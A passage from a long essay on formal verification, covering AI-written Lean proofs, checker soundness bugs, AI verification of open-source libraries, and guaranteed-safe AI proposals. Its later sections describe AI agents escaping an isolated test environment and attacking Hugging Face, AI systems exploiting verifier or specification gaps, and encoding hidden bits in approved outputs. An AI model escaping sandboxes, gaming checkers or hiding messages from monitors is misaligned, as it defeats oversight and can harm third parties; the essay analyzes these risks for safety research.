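Signs of this appeared in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Jane Street's *Formal methods and the future of programming*, a June post on the trading firm's blog, opens with the author recalling having told people for 25 years that the firm was not interested in formal methods.

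Observers disagreed about how far the change had gone. In June, Hansen (2026) wrote in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that verification tools had not noticeably affected the wider culture of software engineering. In November, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had made verification mainstream, pointing to new companies, some large projects, and the number of prominent developers talking about it. This is good evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that most running software has been formally verified. Keles himself doubts that one could say what "correct" means for a user interface.

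### What the advocates got wrong

The advocates' worst forecast is missing from the table because it was a common opinion rather than one person's statement. Many of them argued that nobody would be able to build much larger systems without formal methods, because bugs are frequent and any bug can bring down a system. Hoare asked in 1996 why "twenty years of pessimistic predictions" had turned out false. Cook noted in *Software quality* (2018) that one could ask the same question after another twenty years, since systems had grown far larger and formal methods were still uncommon.

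Fonseca and colleagues found a verified function that could use up a server's memory, which is a clear counterexample to the claim about run-time errors in verified programs. Even if one argues that running out of memory is not a *software* error, a program whose designer left out error handling could still fail when it happens.

McCarthy's forecast about contracts was partly true when he made it. The Orange Book already required some formal proofs for class A1 systems. The Common Criteria, its international successor, also requires formal methods at its highest level. But these contracts are unusual, and it is hard to judge whether they amount to the "many" he predicted without knowing how many he had in mind.

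Hoare proposed the verifying compiler as a research challenge rather than a prediction, so it would be unfair to simply call it a failure. Dafny does much of what he wanted, but the programmer still has to write the specification and often the invariants.

### Looking back at the 1979 paper

In 2019 Lipton had mixed feelings about the paper but thought it made some good points that were still relevant. Harry Lewis, who was editing a collection of classic papers in computer science, had told him that a colleague wanted it left out because of its "polemical overreach". Lewis thought that verification was common for hardware designs but "still a rarity" for large software systems, and Lipton agreed. Lipton asked his readers whether the three of them had missed the point. One answered that they had, "but mostly because the mark moved". This reader said that most researchers no longer wanted to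 prove software perfect and were trying to find more bugs at a lower cost.

In 2022 Lipton repeated the case against proofs, but asked whether there should be "some middle ground". He had helped to find some in the 1970s, when he and De Millo showed that for certain programs a random test has a provably small chance of missing an error. Suppose a program is meant to compute a polynomial of degree 10 or less, and a reader can tell from its code that it computes *some* polynomial of that kind. If it computes the wrong one, the difference between the two polynomials is zero for at most 10 inputs. A single test on an input picked at random from a billion misses the error with probability at most one in 100 million. The method first requires a small proof about the program, and it works only for programs with this sort of structure.

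Gavran (2026) returned to the paper in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* because AI coding had renewed engineers' interest in verification. Aktagon's summary of the essay, under the same title, covers six of the old arguments. It rates as strongest the argument that reliable engineering also needs peer review, layers of defence and decisions about cost, none of which a proof replaces. It also accepts that the step from an informal wish to a formal specification remains unverified. The claim that fully automatic verification is out of reach was plausible in 1979 but is becoming less so.

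The summary is too quick to dismiss the fear that a "VERIFIED" message would make people neglect other defences. It says this fear assumes the worst about engineers, but the designers of Euclid had neglected other defences in just this way.

### The trouble with famous forecasts

The sceptics did badly by the verdicts in the table, but those verdicts are a poor way to judge them. Five of the eleven forecasts use "never" or a similar word, or call something impossible. People remember such forecasts because they are bold, and bold forecasts are easier to refute. Several of the forecasts also come from one paper and the letters responding to it, so they are not independent tests of anyone's judgement.

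The predictions in the less famous letters of 1979 were more accurate. Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a services company, thanked the authors for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his programs. This was sound advice for a manager in his position for the next forty years. Richard Hill wrote that as a user he would much rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year, and most customers have since made the same choice.

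Selection can make the advocates look better too. Hoare said in 2009 that in 1968 he had expected industry not to use proofs widely before he retired. This would be one of the best forecasts in the dispute, but he reported it ten years after it had come true.

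## What AI-written proofs do to the argument about readers

For decades it was hard to test the 1979 claim that nobody has good reason to believe a proof that nobody reads. People wrote most formal proofs, so each of those had at least one reader. In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs far too long for anyone to read. The most famous one settled the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about prime numbers that Rademacher wrongly thought he had settled in 1945.

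On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its library Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in it.

### Checked in a day

The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for this confidence:

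- **The statement is right.** Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
- **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers accepted the export, which is plain data, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

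Andrew Sutherland of MIT published many of the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The export filled 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda, a checker written separately from Lean's own, accepted it in 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes, although the version that came with Lean could not check the proof because it did not support one kind of definition used there. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no added assumptions.

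Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports the same verdict in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both men used Claude to run their checks, but the verdicts came from the proof checkers, not from Claude, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs.

In another announcement from 20 November, *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months. Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good" and asked others to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps. On that day, months of expert reading had produced hope for this proof, while machines were producing near certainty about a proof nobody had read, which is the reverse of what we would expect if belief depended on readers.

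Readers did matter for the statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the proof's code, shows that two of the code's 175,187 files contain the whole claim. People could read those two files and Mathlib's definitions and leave the rest to the checkers. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the definitions in a journal and used them to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... A badly wrong definition would probably have made that proof fail. So the social process had already examined the part of the work that a checker cannot judge before Alpöge's proof existed.

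### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. At 35 lines a page, Maurer's figure for *Principia Mathematica*, it would fill about 2,200 pages instead of 486,000. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that the short version proves exactly the same theorems, and all six checkers he ran accepted it. The rewriting added little certainty but made it conceivable that somebody would read the proof.

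Human understanding was still well behind. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page draft he wrote with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements and proves none of them outright. Yet by 29 November, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) had extended the method to a larger family of functions. According to De Millo and colleagues, mathematicians come to believe a theorem by retelling, generalizing and reusing it. Here they believed the theorem first, and Axiom Math generalized it while Rubinstein's guide still lacked full proofs of its thirteen statements.

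Theoretical computer scientists had seen something similar in October, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The 3SUM hypothesis was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero grows essentially with the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model proved that an exponent of 1.9992 is enough, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof for their paper of 5 October. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves no time in practice. The result is valuable for its ideas, which other researchers can use only if they understand them.

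### Authors who can explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted rules that address this concern. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The organizers feared talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

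For 2027, each submission therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk.

This is good evidence that researchers value understanding separately from correctness. A paper with a flawless proof can now fail because its author cannot explain it. But it doesn't show that people have stopped checking proofs, since the rules still require the paper to include every proof that reviewers need. The rules are also partly a response to volume. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, against about 800 in each of the two previous years.

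Readers must also still check proofs that no machine has checked. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that three of them, none with Lean code, had to be retracted because of a sign error. So the social process continues, but for machine-checked results people now spend most of their effort understanding the proof and examining the statement and the checkers.

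### A false proof that passed two checkers

The checkers themselves needed examining. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explains how this happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When a definition nested one data type inside another in a certain way, the kernel did not check some of the parameters. nanoda did check them, but because of an unrelated bug it did not verify a type's name in another kind of expression. The false proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in a parameter that the kernel did not check. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed in a newer version.

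The usual argument for a second checker is that separately written programs rarely fail on the same proof. But a person or an AI system searching for anything that will pass can produce a proof that exploits two different bugs, as this one did.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He blamed large kernels for such errors. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new data types, whereas Isabelle constructs such types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. Paulson added that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and Rocq too.

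De Moura gives independent checkers more credit. He reports that after the Collatz episode, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialized in security to search Lean's kernel. The system found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) described a bug in Lean's code for cutting up text, which is outside the kernel. The bug made a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear with check marks in every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's library was written for. A successful compile alone would therefore have been weaker evidence than it seemed, which is why the checks of the exported proof mattered so much.

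### Proving the checker correct

In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that people had begun to worry that AI systems would exploit a checker's bugs instead of writing the proofs they had been asked for. He had not seen one do this without being told to, but he decided that the real remedy was a checker with its own proof of correctness. Claude wrote that checker, con-leche, and proved it correct under his close supervision.

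According to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one if set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not mistakes in the compiler that translates it. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method.

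Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so Abramson's regress remains, as it did for Candle. But anyone who doubts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis must now suspect the statement, set theory, or faults that happen to coincide in different compilers and computers. In other projects, the statement is the easiest of these to get wrong, and it has had less scrutiny than Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis.

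### A proved program that always returns 0

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a search program with a proof, using the specification of binary search from the first section. The precondition there was that the array is sorted:

a[j] ≤ a[k] whenever 0 ≤ j < k < n

Now suppose that the formal version has two symbols the wrong way round:

a[j] < a[k] whenever 0 ≤ j ≤ k < n

A hurried reader will still take this to mean "sorted". But it also covers the case j = k, where it requires a[j] < a[j], which is never true. No array with even one element satisfies the precondition. The AI system can therefore submit this program:

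```
result := 0
```

The contract sets no requirement for arrays with elements, so the program cannot violate it on them. For an empty array, 0 is the right answer. The proof is valid and every checker will accept it, but the reader will think the program can search sorted arrays.

A simple defence is to ask for a proof that an ordinary array, such as 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, satisfies the precondition, because the attempt fails immediately.

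Xena gives a mathematical example. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Its negation has a one-line proof, which a careless reader could take for a refutation of Fermat.

Such mismatches occur in practice. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

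Some statements are also too long to inspect easily. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them, and that the best evidence for the statement being right was Axiom's success in proving it. If a definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, so the proof is decent evidence against that kind of mistake. But it isn't evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, like the one in the search program.

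Even a correct formal proof does not guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not follow the argument in its written proof. They also prove that faithful translation from ordinary language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the complexity argument of 1979, this result concerns the general problem, and people can still translate many particular statements correctly. Their example is the more useful warning, because anyone who studies OpenAI's written proof is studying an argument that the machine never checked.

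### The 123 libraries

For software, the largest test so far is Anthropic's work with the verification company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass random data to the library while another program checks for crashes.

OpenNET's Russian-language report on the project (2026) describes how the researchers automatically turned these tests into specifications. While a test tries only some inputs, the specification requires that the test program never crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in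 libexpat, a widely used library.

The proofs are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But they cover only code for RISC-V processors, and most laptops and servers use other kinds of processor. They cover single-threaded test programs, so a function that no test calls remains unproved. The specification also doesn't require correct output, so a compression library that never crashes but returns wrong data would meet it. Claude did prove agreement with the published standard for one piece of software, the zlib code in the Linux kernel.

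Much of the human judgement behind these specifications predates the project, from when people wrote the fuzz tests and chose what to call. Reviewers now mainly need to check the conversion from tests to specifications and the formal description of the machine. Keles points out that this description has to cover the processor and the way Linux runs a program, and that each needs separate validation.

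### Kleppmann's prediction

Kleppmann had predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that proofs were getting cheaper, and that it does not matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. He also expected demand to grow as AI writes more code than people can review, and he would rather have the AI prove its code correct than read it all himself. He thought the difficult part would then be the specification.

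The 123 libraries support his point about cost, because nobody could have paid people to write 180 million lines of proof for free software. The libraries also support his point about invalid proofs, provided the checker is sound.

Keles agrees with much of this but worries about the specifications. When people heard that CompCert or seL4 was verified, they could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because experts had spent years on it, staked their reputations on it, and faced reviewers. An AI system can prove a trivial property as easily as a useful one. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, and the number of experts who can judge a specification has not grown as fast. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified."

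Lean experts have a similar worry about mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcome AI's help but warn that formalizing everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage.

The shortage of reviewers is more serious for some properties than for others. "Does not crash" means much the same for all 123 libraries, so a few experts can review one conversion method and one description of the machine, and everyone can rely on their work. For a payroll program, somebody still has to check each rule. So Kleppmann's forecast is much more plausible for crashes and security holes than for whether ordinary business software does what its users want.

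## What carries over to proposals for provably safe AI, and what does not

Proofs now take less effort, which has made it practical to show that some software never crashes. Some AI researchers want much stronger guarantees. They propose deploying powerful AI systems only with a proof that the systems will not cause serious harm, or a proven bound on the risk that they will. These proposals are usually called guaranteed-safe AI. For them, Smith's and Fetzer's objections about the world outside the proof matter much more than the 1979 objection to unread proofs, which matters little because a small program can check long proofs.

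### Hardware that refuses unproved code

The most ambitious version came from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. They were worried about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Their plan has three steps:

1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge, for example by training neural networks.
2. AI systems rewrite the results as ordinary code, with a machine-checkable proof that the code meets a specification. People stay in charge of the specification, and AI may not write the proof checker.
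3. A worldwide standard requires powerful hardware to run only code that carries such a proof.

Similar checks would control physical devices. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design program, the data centre, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible", and that a system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying some axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some structure satisfies the axioms but violates the property, and a clever adversary may find out how to violate it.

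This works only if the axioms describe the real machine completely and correctly. If they leave something out, the structure that violates the property may not match any existing machine. If they are wrong, the real machine can violate a property that has a valid proof, as Spectre showed.

Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless wrote that it would be "provably physically impossible" for their hardware to break its rules. This claim is very close to thesis T1 of 1990, that proofs can conclusively guarantee performance, which both Fetzer and Martin rejected. Their paper also lists bounding the errors in descriptions of hardware as an open problem, so they knew of the gap between those descriptions and the hardware itself.

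### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also signed a more cautious proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It defines a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

| Component | What it does | Counterpart in the proof of binary search |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings | The rules for integers and arrays |
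| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The postcondition |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model | The proof and its checker |

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow some weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that becomes correct if the computer runs for long enough.

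They rank possible versions of each component. For world models, the lowest rank is having none. Above that are learned simulators that nobody can inspect, then models that experts have fully audited, and finally models proved to agree with the laws of physics. The most demanding specification would cover everything people might want in every situation. They rate verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and strong guarantees starting at level 8.

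The verifier can check each of the AI system's outputs, such as a plan for running a power grid, before anyone acts on it, and this does not require understanding how the system works. CompCert already does this on a small scale when it checks how an unproved program has assigned values to registers. That precedent is encouraging, but CompCert's checker has an exact description of everything relevant to its task, while a verifier for the power grid would need a description of the grid, the weather and the customers.

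### What became of Safeguarded AI

In 2024, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified outputs. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only in this way. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) described nine research teams that would develop quantitative guarantees.

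ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the strand meant to develop specialized AI systems for the work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for training to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

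The new director, Ammann (2026), wrote in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that AI progress has refuted the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This is a serious problem for the original plan, because a gatekeeper gives no protection against a system that somebody runs without one.

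The programme is due to end in 2027. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Some earlier physical projects continue, including one that has modelled drug companies' supply chains.

ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, not because attempts at guarantees had failed, so the change is not evidence that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. But it leaves the original idea largely untested and moves the programme towards software, where proof already has a good record. In HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, expert attackers could not break verified flight-control software, even on a helicopter built to carry a crew.

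### Thule with a world model

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) applies the arguments of the 1979 and 1988 papers to mathematics written by AI. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for guaranteed-safe AI, but it is easy to make. If the designers of the warning system at Thule had used all three components of guaranteed-safe AI, their false assumption about echoes would have gone into the world model, and the moon would still have set off the alarm.

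Some critics have made much the same point. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing library, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers used formal verification to check the lander's software for internal errors. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

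Even the laws of physics are a model that could turn out to be wrong. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a proof of safety might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the specification can require a system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. This is a good answer, and missing facts about a particular place or person are much more likely to cause errors than new physics.

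They also accept the critics' basic point. Their definition promises safety only relative to the world model, and a footnote explains how to allow for a wrong one. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a system with a proof should be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 1/10,000, this is about 90% after 1,000 steps and about 37% after 10,000. The real chance of safety may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

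The design therefore incorporates thesis T2 of 1990, that proofs give only relative, inconclusive evidence of performance. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) readily agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect. The proposal includes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safe backup if they diverge.

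A relative guarantee needs a monitor because its assumptions may be false. A commenter on Ammann's reply objected that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", but that would be true only of an absolute guarantee. The word "guaranteed" makes this misunderstanding likely, much as "verified" did in the 1980s. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, similarly had to explain to Dickson that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of 0%.

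Dickson also raised a practical form of Fetzer's objection. He asked how the buyer of a DNA synthesizer, even with a valid proof, can know that the proof describes the machine they received, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would make a substitution much harder, but buyers would still have to trust that hardware.

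The proposers reply more generally that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and explicit assumptions are better than unstated ones, but this does not show that anyone can build a good enough model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in many of the most worrying scenarios, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I doubt that this follows. A dangerous AI system needs to predict only what its own plan depends on, but the verifier's model must cover everything that could go wrong.

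### Models that allow for ignorance

A model can be vague and still support a proof. Ammann's main answer to the critics is to use a sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more.

For example, suppose the water in a tank is at 40 degrees and must stay below 50. In the model, the heater adds between 0 and 3 degrees a minute. The verifier can prove that running the heater for three minutes is safe without knowing the exact rate, because the water will reach at most 40 + 3 × 3 = 49 degrees. A model that allows up to 12 degrees a minute is more likely to be true, but the verifier could not use it to approve even one minute, because the water might reach 52 degrees. The difficulty is to find a model that is broad enough to be true but specific enough to be useful.

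Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replied that to rule out infection, it would be enough to check that none of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, which would not require predicting the course of an illness.

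This check would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is too hard for current technology. Still, the check shows that Dickson's demand for a precise prediction was too strict. It covers only infection, and Dickson had pointed out that a sequence could also do harm if somebody inserted it directly into a person's cells.

Human behaviour is harder to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of things people might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This could work for pedestrians near a slow robot, because people can only run so fast. But in another comment on Ammann's reply, someone asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model allows any reaction to a message, the verifier cannot prove any message harmless. If the model excludes some reactions, a real reader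 may still have one of them, and the proof would not cover that case.

### Writing down what counts as harm

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis complained about a railway payroll with more than 3,000 pay rates. A railway at least has a wage agreement to consult, but no such document exists for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the word is vague and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. They also warn against using a simple substitute for harm, which may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a system searches for plans that satisfy the substitute. This effect is known as Goodhart's law.

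People can avoid part of this difficulty by specifying only a machine's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish these specifications from ones about outcomes, nearly the same distinction as McCarthy's between illocutionary and perlocutionary specifications. The output specification "The synthesizer never makes a sequence on this list of pathogens" needs no theory of harm and hardly any biology, but it doesn't cover new pathogens. The outcome specification "The synthesizer never makes anything that harms people" does cover them, but proving it requires a definition of harm and a model of the human body.

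An argument that Kallel and El Louadi base on Fetzer implies that a machine could not check whether a definition of harm is the right one. They apply the argument to mathematical questions, but it works just as well for harm. To compare the definition with what people mean, a machine would need a formal statement of what people mean. Somebody would then have to check that statement, and so on, until a person judges that some formal text says the right thing.

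The argument shows that people have to make this judgement, but not that it is especially difficult. AI can help, for instance by finding cases where two proposed definitions disagree, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. People may also have little to read. Kallel and El Louadi found that the statements made up only 0.26% of the Lean text in ten mathematical results that OpenAI published in August 2026. Those statements still contained 218 custom definitions that only specialists could judge.

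With guaranteed-safe AI, reviewers would also have to read the world model, which could be far longer than the specification. However, they can test a world model by comparing its predictions with measurements, whereas nobody can measure whether a definition of harm is right.

### Networks that nobody designed for proof

Leroy and the developers of seL4 designed their software so that they could prove it correct. Developers of neural networks instead adjust millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network performs well. A proof about ordinary code can follow the programmer's explanation of why the code works, but nobody has such an explanation for most of what a large network does.

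People can prove some things about networks. A tiny one shows how. It has an input x between −1 and 1, two units and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method calculates a range for each unit separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so this method can only prove that y is at most 2. It ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1.

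An exact method considers two cases. If x is at least 0, then y = x, and otherwise y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the claim. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰. Practical tools combine quickly computed ranges with as few cases as possible.

These tools mostly prove narrow properties, such as that no tiny change to a particular picture will change the network's label for it. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an online summary with no named author, reports that they can handle networks of up to about a million neurons in specialized cases. This rough figure isn't directly comparable with a parameter count, since one neuron can have thousands of parameters. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, completely intractable.

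Besides size, another problem is specifying what to prove. "The label stays the same" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "the model does not deceive its user". Hatfield-Dodds also warned against proofs that treat a network's rounded numbers as exact. Proofs about binary search went wrong in a similar way when they assumed unbounded integers.

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by deploying ordinary code instead of neural networks. They argue that networks are valuable because they learn well, and that once a network has learned something, ordinary code could do the same work just as fast. They suggest two ways to obtain the code. One is to have an AI system write down what it knows, but they admit that this might need artificial general intelligence, which could be too late. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code will match machine learning at the tasks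 machine learning does best.

The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues allows developers to check the network's outputs instead of proving the network itself correct. This approach is more promising because it has already worked inside CompCert and doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network. But it makes the quality of the world model even more important.

### A system that searches for the gaps

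Unlike a compiler, an AI system that has to get its plans past a verifier may effectively look for errors in its own specification, even without any hostile aim. Suppose it has to find the cheapest plan that the verifier accepts, and the world model is wrong about one plan in 1,000. If it chose at random, it would pick a bad plan 0.1% of the time. But if the model leaves out some of the costs of the bad plans, they will look cheapest, and the system will pick one nearly every time.

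Systems can also search for gaps on purpose. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation, but the agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses to get out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

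Kang and Kim point out that a proof, unlike a list of passed tests, can cover every possible attack. But they add that a proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere, for example to the soundness of the verifier. A proof that the environment was isolated might have stopped the agents, provided the proof's model of the environment included the registry and everything the registry could reach.

An AI system might also hide something harmful in an output that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the output is the only acceptable one. A system choosing among 1,024 acceptable answers can encode 10 bits in its choice, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If there is only one acceptable answer, the system can either give it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical tasks have many good answers, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

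### Choosing easier tasks

Several things have changed in the verifiers' favour since 1979. Proofs are becoming easy to produce, so it may be practical to verify a new plan every hour. De Millo and colleagues could point to software that businesses needed however messy its rules were, whereas advocates of guaranteed-safe AI can start with tasks whose surroundings are easy to describe, as those of line 14 of the Paris Métro were. Ammann recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains but considers it unsuitable for chatbots, because language is too open a domain.

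Designers can also reduce how far ahead the verifier has to check. In the black-box simplex architecture, for example, a powerful AI controller runs the system only as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring it to safety. If the AI controller is about to make that impossible, the backup takes over. The verifier needs to check only about two steps ahead.

This makes the proofs much easier, but the risk that the model is wrong still accumulates over the whole run. A system that runs for 10,000 steps has 10,000 chances to encounter a situation that its model describes incorrectly, even if the verifier checks only two steps at a time. The monitor has to catch these errors.

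Another limit of narrow tasks is that a proof about a power grid's controller, for example, does not restrain a general-purpose AI system that somebody else is running. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, and that secure software, power and water systems would give a rogue AI system fewer ways to do damage. This seems plausible to me, but it is an argument for making society harder to attack, which is a more modest goal than proving powerful AI safe.

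### When 1 in a million means 1 in 1,000

Rare errors were tolerable in a telephone exchange, but nobody can fix a catastrophe afterwards, so the remaining risk matters much more here. Probabilistic guarantees make it possible to add up that risk. The following numbers are invented:

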